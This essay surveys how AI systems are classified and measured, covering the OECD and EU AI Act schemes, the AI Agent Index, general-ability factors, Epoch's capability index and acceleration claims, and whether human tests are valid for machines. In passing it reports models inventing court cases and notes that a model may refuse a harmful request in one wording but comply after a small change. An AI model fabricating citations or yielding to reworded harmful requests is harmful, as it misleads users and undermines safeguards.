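AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go better than any professional, but none of these answers reflects that. A regulator would be far more interested in the credit-scoring system, even though it might use only a simple statistical model.

People agreed more about specific applications, such as credit scoring, than about general systems, such as voice assistants. They also agreed more about social and economic effects than about technical details, where they left many answers blank or uncertain because they lacked the information. This makes language models hard to classify, since they are very general and their developers often keep technical details private. The OECD partly avoided this problem by classifying GPT-3 for a single use, and noted that the same model should get different treatment if it gave medical advice.

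The European Union's AI Act also classifies systems mainly by use. According to the OECD, the original proposal has four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Such levels are typically assigned by how serious the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether they can avoid it. By these criteria, a simple credit-scoring program can rank as riskier than the world's best chess engine. The Act's compute threshold applies to the underlying model whatever its use, so a bank's loan assistant and the model inside it could fall under different sets of rules.

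### Indexes of AI agents

AI agents are hard to classify by use because one agent can do many jobs. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that no structured framework existed for documenting agents, and in *The AI Agent Index* they started the first public database of agents in use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 agents in more depth, with 45 items of information on each.

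Staufer and colleagues did not try to settle what an agent is. They combined four properties from earlier definitions and turned some of them into practical tests:

- **Autonomy:** it does most of the work itself but may rely on the user for critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity:** it can take a high-level goal and reliably use tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions.
- **Interaction:** it can choose its tools and make changes on a computer.
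- **Generality:** it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

An agent also had to be important, for example because people searched for it at least 10,000 times or because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. It had to be open to the public and usable without programming expertise. The index would therefore leave out an equally capable agent that came from an unknown start-up or that a company used only internally. These criteria make sense for an index of products that affect many people, but they do not measure ability.

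The 30 agents fall into three groups by how people use them. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a browser or a device's operating system, and 13 automate business processes. Sorting them by safety would have been difficult, because Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They did not test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries.

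### Four systems under four classifications

The entries below cover four systems: a pocket calculator, Stockfish, a language model that drafts advertisements in a chat window, and the same model with a browser and access to the user's files, which let it research and publish an advertisement. Morris and colleagues rated the calculator and Stockfish. The other entries are what each scheme's rules seem to imply.

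| Classification | Calculator | Stockfish | Language model | Same model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Level 0, narrow | Level 5, narrow | General | General, perhaps at a higher level |
| OECD framework (autonomy of action) | Not AI | High, like AlphaGo Zero | Low, like GPT-3 | Medium or high |
| EU risk level | Probably outside the Act | Minimal, if the Act applies | Limited or minimal | Limited or minimal |
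| AI Agent Index | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Included if public and important enough |

Levels of AGI groups the two versions of the language model together, apart from Stockfish. On the OECD's question about autonomy, the version with tools is closer to Stockfish than to the chat version. The index separates the version with tools from the other three systems.

If a bank used the two versions of the model to assess loan applications, both would move to the EU's high-risk level. Their abilities would not change, so they would keep the same places in the Levels of AGI.

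Even when two schemes use the same word, such as "autonomy", it can have different meanings. The OECD's raters judged AlphaGo Zero highly autonomous, presumably because nobody helps it choose its moves. Morris and colleagues have a separate autonomy scale, from 0 to 5, that describes how people and AI divide the work. On that scale, a chess program that a player trains with is a "collaborator", at level 3. The same program could be at a different level with a different user, because greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but users don't have to allow it.

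These schemes can all be right, since they serve different purposes. An airport groups bats with birds because both can hit a plane, while a zoologist groups bats with whales because both are mammals. But the zoologist's grouping is useful beyond its original purpose, because someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can expect it to have hair and feed its young on milk. Learning that an AI system is "high-risk" or "browser-based", by contrast, allows few predictions about its memory or reasoning.

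### Why biology's methods do not carry over

An animal's zoological group helps predict its traits because related animals inherit many of the same ones. AI systems have ancestors too, but their traits often come from several unrelated sources. DeepSeek, for example, made small reasoning models by training existing models from Alibaba and Meta on the outputs of its own R1. Each got its initial parameters from an Alibaba or Meta model and much of its way of reasoning from R1.

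Biology has complications of this kind, such as hybrids and bacteria that exchange genes, but all known organisms share a common ancestor and a nearly identical genetic code. A calculator, a chess engine and a language model share nothing comparable.

Ancestry is easier to trace among agents. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in the index relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Sorting agents by model family would still give very different groups from sorting them by how people use them. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and ChatGPT Atlas are in different groups in the index because the first is a chat application and the second is a browser.

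Bhatnagar and colleagues preferred to sort by behaviour, though they did not rule out family trees. The Templeton World Charity Foundation describes another approach, by the neuroethologist Andrew Barron and the philosophers Marta Halina and Colin Klein. They explain the evolution of cognition as a series of major transitions and use these to compare intelligence across the tree of life, robots and AI. Such a classification could group two systems because their organisation is similar, even if they share no ancestor.

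AI systems are difficult to classify by behaviour because versions don't last long. Anthropic's Opus models went from version 4.5 to 5.5 in about a year, with at least two others in between. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders may be unable to test it again, whereas a zoologist can usually find another animal of the same species decades later. Product names are also unreliable labels. ChatGPT has kept its name through many changes of model, so a rating of "ChatGPT" means little without a date.

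Instructions can also change a system's behaviour. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 "Expert" for the quality of its best images, but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice because most people couldn't write the prompts needed to produce such images. Skilled users sold prompts to others. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics* that a language model may also refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply after a small change. Animals' behaviour also varies with the situation, but a single sentence rarely changes it this much.

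Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose profiling each version of a system within a particular field of use and repeating the tests to detect changes. They would deliberately vary the wording and situation of the tests and treat the system's stability as one of its traits. This is a sensible way to describe behaviour that keeps changing, though a developer's update can make the profile obsolete.

### What counts as one system

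A classification also needs a rule for what counts as one system. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's software than with the benchmark organisers' software. If the software counts as part of the system, these are results for two different systems. If only the model counts, one system has two scores, and someone has to decide which to use.

Teams of agents make classification harder. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time. If three copies try independently and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer, the team succeeds about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). A classification with a threshold at 90% would put the team in a higher class than its members, although all three are the same model.

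The question of which tools to allow also applies to the people in the comparison. Morris and colleagues suggest judging a self-driving car against a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. In other cases they leave open whether people should have tools, and whether those tools can include AI, in which case both sides of the comparison would contain AI.

Staufer and colleagues described each product in their index by the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up with it. One entry for a business platform can therefore stand for thousands of different agents, most of them weaker than the one described. This may be the right choice for someone worried about what a product could do, but it is a poor guide to what a typical customer has.

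Bhatnagar and colleagues planned to include both collectives and their members, much as a biologist can study both a hive and its bees. For AI, that would mean recording the model's version, its tools, its instructions and the number of copies working together. Ten models, five sets of tools and four team sizes would already make 200 combinations, even if the instructions stayed the same.

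## Whether AI ability can be put on one scale

Anyone who wants a standard measure has to decide whether one number can describe how capable an AI system is. Supporters of a single scale think it can, at least roughly, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. One number can then predict much of a model's performance across benchmarks. It also lets people compare models released years apart, even though individual tests stop separating models once most of them score near the maximum.

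Opponents reply that scores on different tests rise together largely because newer models are bigger and learn from much the same text, so a single number partly measures size and hides how uneven a model's abilities are. Some critics reject every general measure, arguing that no collection of tests can represent all the tasks people might give a machine.

There is also a dispute about units. A scale that ranks models correctly may still be useless for showing whether progress is speeding up.

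### The general factor in language models

People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variation, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, updated 2024). Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in AI, using public results from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

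Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran a similar analysis in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using results from HELM, a large suite of language tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) report similar analyses that include newer models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
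| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor, 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90% |

The three factors in the 2023 HELM study were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, a difference that a single score would not show. However, 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly. The factors also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a more general factor could still underlie all three.

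Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample, even after discarding near-duplicates from an initial 3,862 models. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, well above the figure for humans. They expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

Some of the difference between AI models and people comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less random error, which weakens correlations. If human tests have a reliability of 0.88, removing the error would raise an average correlation of 0.50 to about 0.57, still below the 0.73 for AI models. The AI tests also covered a narrower range of abilities, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and tests of similar abilities correlate more strongly.

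*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* attributes the strong factor it found partly to a fault in the benchmarks. If ten tests all measure nearly the same thing, testers learn little from running all ten. The paper proposes new tests of distinct, basic abilities, which could also show whether the factor still appears outside the usual benchmarks.

### What the factor may reflect

A small example shows how model size can create a general factor. Suppose two small models and two large ones take a coding test and a writing test:

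| Model | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 40 | 30 |
| Small B | 30 | 40 |
| Large A | 80 | 70 |
| Large B | 70 | 80 |

The correlation between coding and writing across all four models is 0.88, but among models of the same size, the one that is better at coding is always worse at writing. An analyst who saw only the correlation would conclude that the two abilities go together, while a developer choosing between two models of the same size would have to trade one for the other.

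Real data show some of this effect. Kearns found a dominant factor that appeared to reflect size, and all three factors in the HELM study correlated with size. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the correlation between size and general ability was 0.54, so size accounted for under a third of the variation in ability. Differences in training could explain most of the rest, but Ilić and Gignac had too little information about them.

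Release dates can have a similar effect, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer estimated how much each test score rises with time and subtracted that trend, leaving only how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date. The main component still accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Progress over time therefore does not fully explain the result, but the adjustment does not remove the effects of shared training data or of some developers having more money than others.

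Krakauer also argues, from limited evidence, that the general factor is weakening, which would make a single score less informative. On a set of four tests, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group contains only four models, and when Krakauer instead added models to the sample one at a time, the main component always accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

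Krakauer's evidence for specialisation beneath the general factor is also weaker than it looks. He removed the general component from five tests and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. Subtracting each model's overall level produces negative correlations anyway, because a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. If the five tests count about equally and vary about equally, the remaining correlations have to average around −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

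Competition mathematics and expert-level science were still positively correlated after the subtraction, as were school arithmetic and programming. This suggests at least two groups of abilities, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

Even a very strong general factor would not show that a model has a single general ability. Expensive cars tend to be faster, quieter and more comfortable, so a factor analysis of cars would find a general factor, but no single part of a car causes all three. Psychologists disagree about the same question in people. Krakauer distinguishes the finding that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others from the claim that a single mental capacity causes this, which several theories deny.

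One score may be good enough to predict how a model will do on a test, even if we don't know why the two are related. A buyer can likewise use a car's price to guess how comfortable it is.

Models can also have very uneven abilities even when factor analysis finds a strong factor. The analysis misses any weakness that all the models share, such as forgetting yesterday's conversation, so the models could all be ranked on one scale and still lack an ability that nearly every person has.

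### How Epoch joins benchmarks that few models share

The best-known single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it, which is meant to compare models that have never taken the same test. Such pairs are common because testers stop using easy benchmarks and weak models score almost nothing on hard ones.

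Their formula closely resembles an item response model, but treats a whole benchmark as one question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the item response model, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. Neither has taken the other's test, but a third model has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both tests, the curve puts the third model 2 units above the easy benchmark and 2 units below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 4 units more difficult, and the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one.

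In practice, many models together can link the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer searched for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced those scores. To fix the scale, they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

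Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. A model's score can shift slightly when new results arrive, even if its own results have not changed.

The single number reproduces most benchmark results fairly well. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. This measures fit rather than prediction, because the same scores helped determine each model's capability.

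METR's time horizons provide a better check. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had measured to estimate how capability relates to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the time horizons of the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. Pooling tests therefore seems to capture something that most single tests miss, though METR's tasks and many of the pooled benchmarks involve programming.

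The exceptions also form a pattern. Claude models did better than expected on a software benchmark and worse than expected on one that requires identifying places from images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A separate analysis of nearly the same data, which Ho and colleagues cite, found a second component that its author named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

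Epoch partly allows for such differences by publishing separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. If a model scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, its mathematics results are typical of a model with a general score of 160. The index only compares models with one another, so these scores do not mean that the model is better at mathematics than at software in any absolute sense.

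A general score also depends on how testers divide up their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information about the models.

### Anthropic's version

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Epoch's method, explains that Anthropic adapted the method for its own index, AECI, which combines public and internal benchmarks. Internal benchmarks help because a developer can keep adding hard ones and can exclude their questions from training data. But they also prevent outsiders from seeing what raises a model's score on the index.

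The choice of benchmarks could matter most for the newest models. According to Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, outsiders believed that Claude Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he notes that Anthropic's AECI scores correlate well with METR's time horizons and suggests that this would make sense if AECI depends heavily on agentic coding. He used the correlation to estimate a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos. METR's tasks could not measure much beyond 16 hours, so they could not test his estimate.

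The two versions agree closely for some older models. Jared Kaplan's post gave AECI scores for four OpenAI models that Ho and colleagues had also rated. The scales use different units, so the table shows each step as a share of the distance from GPT-4o to o3.

| Step | Ho and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 43% | 45% |
| GPT-4.5 to o1 | 26% | 25% |
| o1 to o3 | 31% | 30% |

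Two organisations with different collections of tests spaced the same models almost identically, which supports a single scale. But they used the same kind of formula, probably shared some tests, and compared only four models, all from one company. Those models are also old, and the disputes about acceleration concern models that score far higher.

### The case against any general measure

Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case against general benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After several rooms of odd collections, he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

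Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general ability. Any set of questions is finite, and its designers choose from whatever material they have, usually without a theory of what general ability would include. A high score shows only that a system does well on those questions, but people read it as progress towards intelligence. Raji and colleagues would still use benchmarks for specific tasks, alongside tests of particular behaviours, audits, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes.

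In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues object more to AGI as a goal than to measuring it. They think talk of AGI creates a false impression of agreement and lets researchers put off deciding what a system should be able to do. Choosing goals also involves values, which a general score can hide. They want researchers to set specific goals, pursue several at once and involve more of the people affected. Testers would then measure how well a system meets each goal.

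*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and a colleague, argues that even human abilities are specialised, and that people notice this less because they judge generality by what people can do. It proposes that developers aim for systems that can learn to surpass people at any important task, including tasks that people can't do at all. Under this approach, how quickly a system learns something new would matter more than how many tasks on a list it can complete.

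This last proposal only partly solves the problem. A system may learn chemistry quickly and carpentry slowly, so anyone comparing two systems' speed of learning has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Leike and Hutter's result on universal intelligence shows how much such weights can matter.

No test can contain everything, as Raji and colleagues argue, but a summary can be useful without being complete. A consumer price index covers only a sample of goods, yet it shows roughly how fast prices are rising. Statisticians can choose sensible weights for those goods because they know how households spend their money. There is no comparable basis for weighting mental tasks. The weights in an AI index depend largely on which benchmarks people have built, and those favour mathematics, programming and reasoning because the answers are easy to check.

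A general score is more useful to some people than to others. A hospital that wants a system to summarise patients' records should test it on patients' records, and an index would add little. Someone who wants to know whether this year's models are generally better than last year's can't run thousands of such tests, but an index gives a quick answer. The critics' argument is much stronger against using an index to decide whether a system is safe or fit for a particular job.

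### Units and the appearance of acceleration

Suppose the best models in three successive years score 100, 110 and 130 on an index. The gain was 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, so progress seems to have doubled in speed. Numbering the models 1, 2 and 3 instead keeps them in the same order, but each year's gain is then 1 and progress seems steady. If the index is valid only for ranking models, the two sets of numbers are equally correct, and there is no fact about which year's gain was larger.

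Epoch's zero and unit are arbitrary, but this doesn't affect claims of acceleration. Subtracting 100 from scores of 100, 110 and 130 and dividing by 10 gives 0, 1 and 3, and the second gain is still twice the first. Such claims are affected when a change stretches one part of the scale more than another, as renumbering does here.

A defender of the index can fairly reply that ranks throw information away. Benchmark scores also show by how much one model beat another. But turning those scores into amounts of ability takes an assumption, and different assumptions give different answers. Suppose that three yearly models answer 50%, 73% and 88% of the questions on one benchmark correctly:

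| How the analyst counts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 50 | 73 | 88 | Slowing |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | Accelerating |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | Steady |

Epoch AI's S-shaped curve amounts to the last row, with adjustments for each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch says the scale is linear and that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

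The best defence of this choice is that one simple curve fits many different benchmarks. If an analyst stretched the top of the scale, each benchmark's curve would become lopsided in its own way, and fitting the same data would require a more complicated formula. Scientists often prefer the scale on which their laws are simplest, which is a good reason to use Epoch's units. But a simple formula for test scores does not show that equal steps on the scale bring equal gains in anything outside the tests.

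Time horizons show how much the choice can matter. By the figures given earlier, the best horizon rose from 2 seconds with GPT-2 in February 2019 to 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Progress in those last six months was nearly 40 times as fast as before if measured in hours per year, but only about twice as fast if measured in doublings per year.

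Ho and colleagues found that a one-unit rise in capability goes with a time horizon about 40 times as long, so a straight line on their scale is an exponential curve in hours. Progress can look steady on one chart and explosive on the other, even though the two show largely the same thing. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration, it used the logarithm of the time horizon, because progress in that form is close to a straight line. This is convenient for forecasting, but it means the analysts chose the unit partly by how progress looked in it.

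### How far the evidence of acceleration survives

On their own scale, Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, a 1.95-fold acceleration. When they tested their method on simulated data in which progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. They recommend using the method as an alarm that prompts a search for other evidence.

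Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It estimates that growth on the index sped up by 90% starting in April 2024, but that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40%, starting in October of that year.

Several measures changed in the same year, which supports the index by making it less likely that the change came only from how one scale was built. This support would be stronger if the measures were more independent. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three on which it found acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

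Only the measure based on the WeirdML benchmark showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on working under such limits, which may explain the lack of acceleration. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect.

Changing the mix of benchmarks in an index could also make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose coding ability rises by 20 points every year and writing ability by 5. An index that weights them equally rises by 12.5 points a year. If testers then add harder coding benchmarks until coding makes up 80% of the index, the index rises by 17 points a year, 36% faster, although neither ability is improving any faster. Testers have a good reason to add such benchmarks, since they need tests that distinguish the newest models.

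These problems also affect METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, though METR had other evidence too. The direction of the change is easier to believe than its size. A large acceleration could be explained away only if the scale were badly stretched or its contents had changed a lot, but much smaller flaws could mean that the true factor is 1.4 rather than 1.9.

One way to give the points a meaning outside the tests is to convert them into computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute raises capability when the training method stays the same. The average yearly gain of 0.55 units is equivalent to about 16 times as much compute using their figures for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, and nearly 100 times as much using their figures for LLaMA 3.1. The conversion still varies too much between model families to settle a disagreement about a factor of two.

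Some comparisons of AI progress don't need a numerical scale. If one developer took 12 months to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of o1 and another took six, the second was twice as fast between those levels, whatever numbers they are given. Analysts can also measure how many months open models lag behind closed ones. This method doesn't work for the newest models, because nobody has made the same advance before.

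### What would settle it

Better data would resolve part of the dispute. Testers could run the same broad set of tasks on old and new models, instead of relying on a table that is four-fifths empty. Many old models are still available to download. The set should include abilities that current benchmarks neglect, such as hearing, memory from one day to the next and dealing with other people. If the general factor remained strong among models of similar size and date, the case for a single scale would be much stronger.

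Before releasing a new kind of test, its designers could ask one group to predict each model's results using its index score and another to predict them using its whole ability profile. If the profiles predicted no better, the extra numbers would be of little use for that purpose. ADeLe's results suggest that extra detail helps a little, since its ratings predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks slightly better than a single difficulty rating did.

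To learn whether a single model has something like a general ability, researchers would have to change one model instead of comparing many. They could give copies of it extra training in mathematics, law or music and see what else improved. Improvement across many other subjects would suggest a shared ability. If only the trained subject improved, that would suggest the factor comes mostly from developers improving everything at once. Training otherwise similar models on texts that don't overlap would show how much of the correlation comes from shared data.

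The index has equal units if a 10-point gain has the same effect at the bottom of the scale as at the top. To test this, researchers could give people models from different points on the index and measure how much working time each 10-point step saves on a fixed set of jobs. If each step saved about the same share of the time, claims about the speed of progress would have a definite meaning, at least for those jobs.

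Putting AI ability on one scale requires deciding how much coding should count compared with conversation or care work, and experiments cannot settle that. Two people could agree on every score and still rank the same models differently because they want to use the models for different things.

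## Whether a test made for people measures the same thing in a machine

Combining test scores into one scale is useful only if each score means what people think it means. Many AI tests were first written for people, and an examiner can infer more from a person's result than whether they can answer the questions. For example, someone who passes a bar exam has almost certainly learned not to invent court cases. GPT-4 also passed a bar exam, but AI models still invent cases, and a US judge sanctioned three lawyers who had cited some. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* to warn against crediting a machine with human abilities because it did well on a human test.

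When psychologists give an existing test to a new group of people, such as speakers of another language, they check for measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same construct in the same way in both groups. Few AI researchers make this check before comparing a model's score with a person's.

### Measurement invariance

A test is invariant between two groups if

P(x | θ, g) = P(x | θ)

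Here x is a set of answers, θ is the test-taker's level of whatever the test measures, and g is the test-taker's group. If θ is known, also knowing the group should not help predict the answers. A mathematics question about cricket scores might fail this condition between England and the United States, because equally good pupils in the two countries could have different chances of answering it correctly.

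In a standard test of short-term memory, the tester reads a list of digits aloud once and the person repeats them from memory. Only 17.5% of people in their late twenties can repeat nine. Suppose two people can each remember six digits. If the tester reads nine digits to one of them but gives the other a printed list to keep, the first will probably fail and the second will pass, although their memories are equally good.

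A language model is in the same position as the second person, because the whole list stays in its input while it writes the answer. Every digit it writes can depend on any part of that list. Its score therefore measures how accurately it copies, and is weak evidence of what it could retain once the list was gone.

In practice, analysts often test for invariance with a simple equation for each question or test:

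score = α + λθ + ε

The intercept α is the expected score when θ is zero, λ is the loading (how much the score rises with each unit of θ), and ε is random error. Analysts estimate α and λ separately for each group and compare the estimates.

| What matches between the groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|
| Which questions go with which ability | The broad structure of abilities |
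| The loadings as well | The gaps between test-takers within each group |
| The intercepts as well | The average levels of the two groups |

A claim that AI is above or below the human level requires all three to match. Suppose that a test has α = 50 and λ = 10 for people. For AI models, λ is also 10, but α is 70 because some of the questions were in their training data. A model with θ = 0 then scores 70, the same as a person with θ = 2. If this raised every model's score equally, the test still ranks the models correctly against each other, but it overrates them all relative to people.

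Invariance is hard to achieve even among people. Romero and colleagues note that psychologists' attempts to build "culture-free" tests basically failed.

### IQ scores without general ability

In 2003 a program of about 960 lines scored close to the human average on IQ tests (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*). It looked for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then applied stock rules for that type. To continue a series, it checked a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a constant. To complete two words with the same letters, it searched a word list.

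Sanghi and Dowe's program averaged 96 over 12 tests. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but 59, 60 and 84 on three tests from websites. It had no code for working out who is tallest from a set of comparisons, or for solving picture puzzles. They reformatted most of the questions by hand before entering them. For questions the program could not read, they gave it the score expected from guessing.

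In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving a computer a new set of intelligence tests, which he and other researchers would write. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that Sanghi and Dowe's 2003 program had already taken up this challenge. But that program had taken existing IQ tests. Sanghi and Dowe had written that it would fail a test with unfamiliar kinds of question, which a new set could easily have included.

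Language models are far more general than that program, but their IQ results are also hard to interpret. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave ten models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the test of adult mental ability that psychologists use most. Clinical psychologists scored the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

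Nine of the ten models reached at least the 99.5th percentile for working memory. Of the six that could process images, five were in the bottom 1% for perceptual reasoning, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was at the 10th percentile. The six models' verbal scores were 64 to 89 points higher than their perceptual scores, and only about 0.2% of people have gaps that large. An average of the two scores would be a poor guide to either ability.

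The scores of Gemini Nano, a small Google model, are the clearest sign that the digit test measured something different in models than in people. Gemini Nano scored in the top 1% for repeating digits forwards but at the 2nd percentile for reversing them, and it could reverse no more than three. Fewer than one person in 1,000 has such a large difference between the two scores. The difference would be very odd in someone holding the digits in mind, but it is unsurprising in a system that copies well and reorders badly. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledged that turning spoken tests into prompts sometimes gave models an advantage, because they could see the full text while answering.

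### Newer models on harder versions

The Wechsler digit test stops at nine digits, so it cannot distinguish between models that all repeat nine. For *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues wrote similar tests with strings of up to 1,600 characters and gave them to six Gemini models and several OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.4. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the Gemini models.

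| Test | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the matching string of digits | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Find the reversed string | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Algebra described in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| The same kind of algebra in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Complete a visual pattern | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Find what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

Even with longer strings, the first test no longer measures memory. The question shows the string and four possible answers together, so a patient person could also answer correctly by comparing them digit by digit. The new tests have no human norms, since the researchers scored models against an earlier model.

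The two algebra tests are more informative because they use the same mathematics in different formats. A tester who used only pictures would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak at algebra, when most of its trouble was with the pictures. A picture puzzle can be a good test of reasoning for people with normal sight, but for that model it was partly a test of vision.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret the gap between words and pictures as a sign of fundamental limits in how the models are built. Their newest results weaken that conclusion, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% in both formats. The model was still weaker on the other two visual tests, but each has fewer than 50 questions, so the margin of error is wide.

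### False beliefs about popcorn

Psychologists test children's theory of mind (their grasp of what others believe or want) with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a closed bag that contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". A child who understands that Sam can be wrong will answer that Sam expects chocolate.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve theory-of-mind problems about as well as nine-year-old children. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the stories so that the character Sam should no longer expect chocolate, then measured the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to each possible next word.

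| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer, "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has said that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% |

GPT-3.5 had given "chocolate" a probability of 99% in the original story, where that was the correct answer, so the changes barely affected its response. Irrelevant details could have a larger effect. When the bag was transparent and the prompt was about what Sam loved eating, the model gave "popcorn" a higher probability than "chocolate", but adding an extra space between two sentences reversed the order.

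Kosinski argued that people must either accept that a model which passes these tests has a theory of mind, or stop trusting the tests for children. Ullman rejects that choice. A test can be valid for people because we have good reason to think they solve it by reasoning about beliefs, while a machine may solve it in another way. In measurement terms, the test may be valid for people but not invariant across people and machines, meaning that it doesn't measure the same thing in both.

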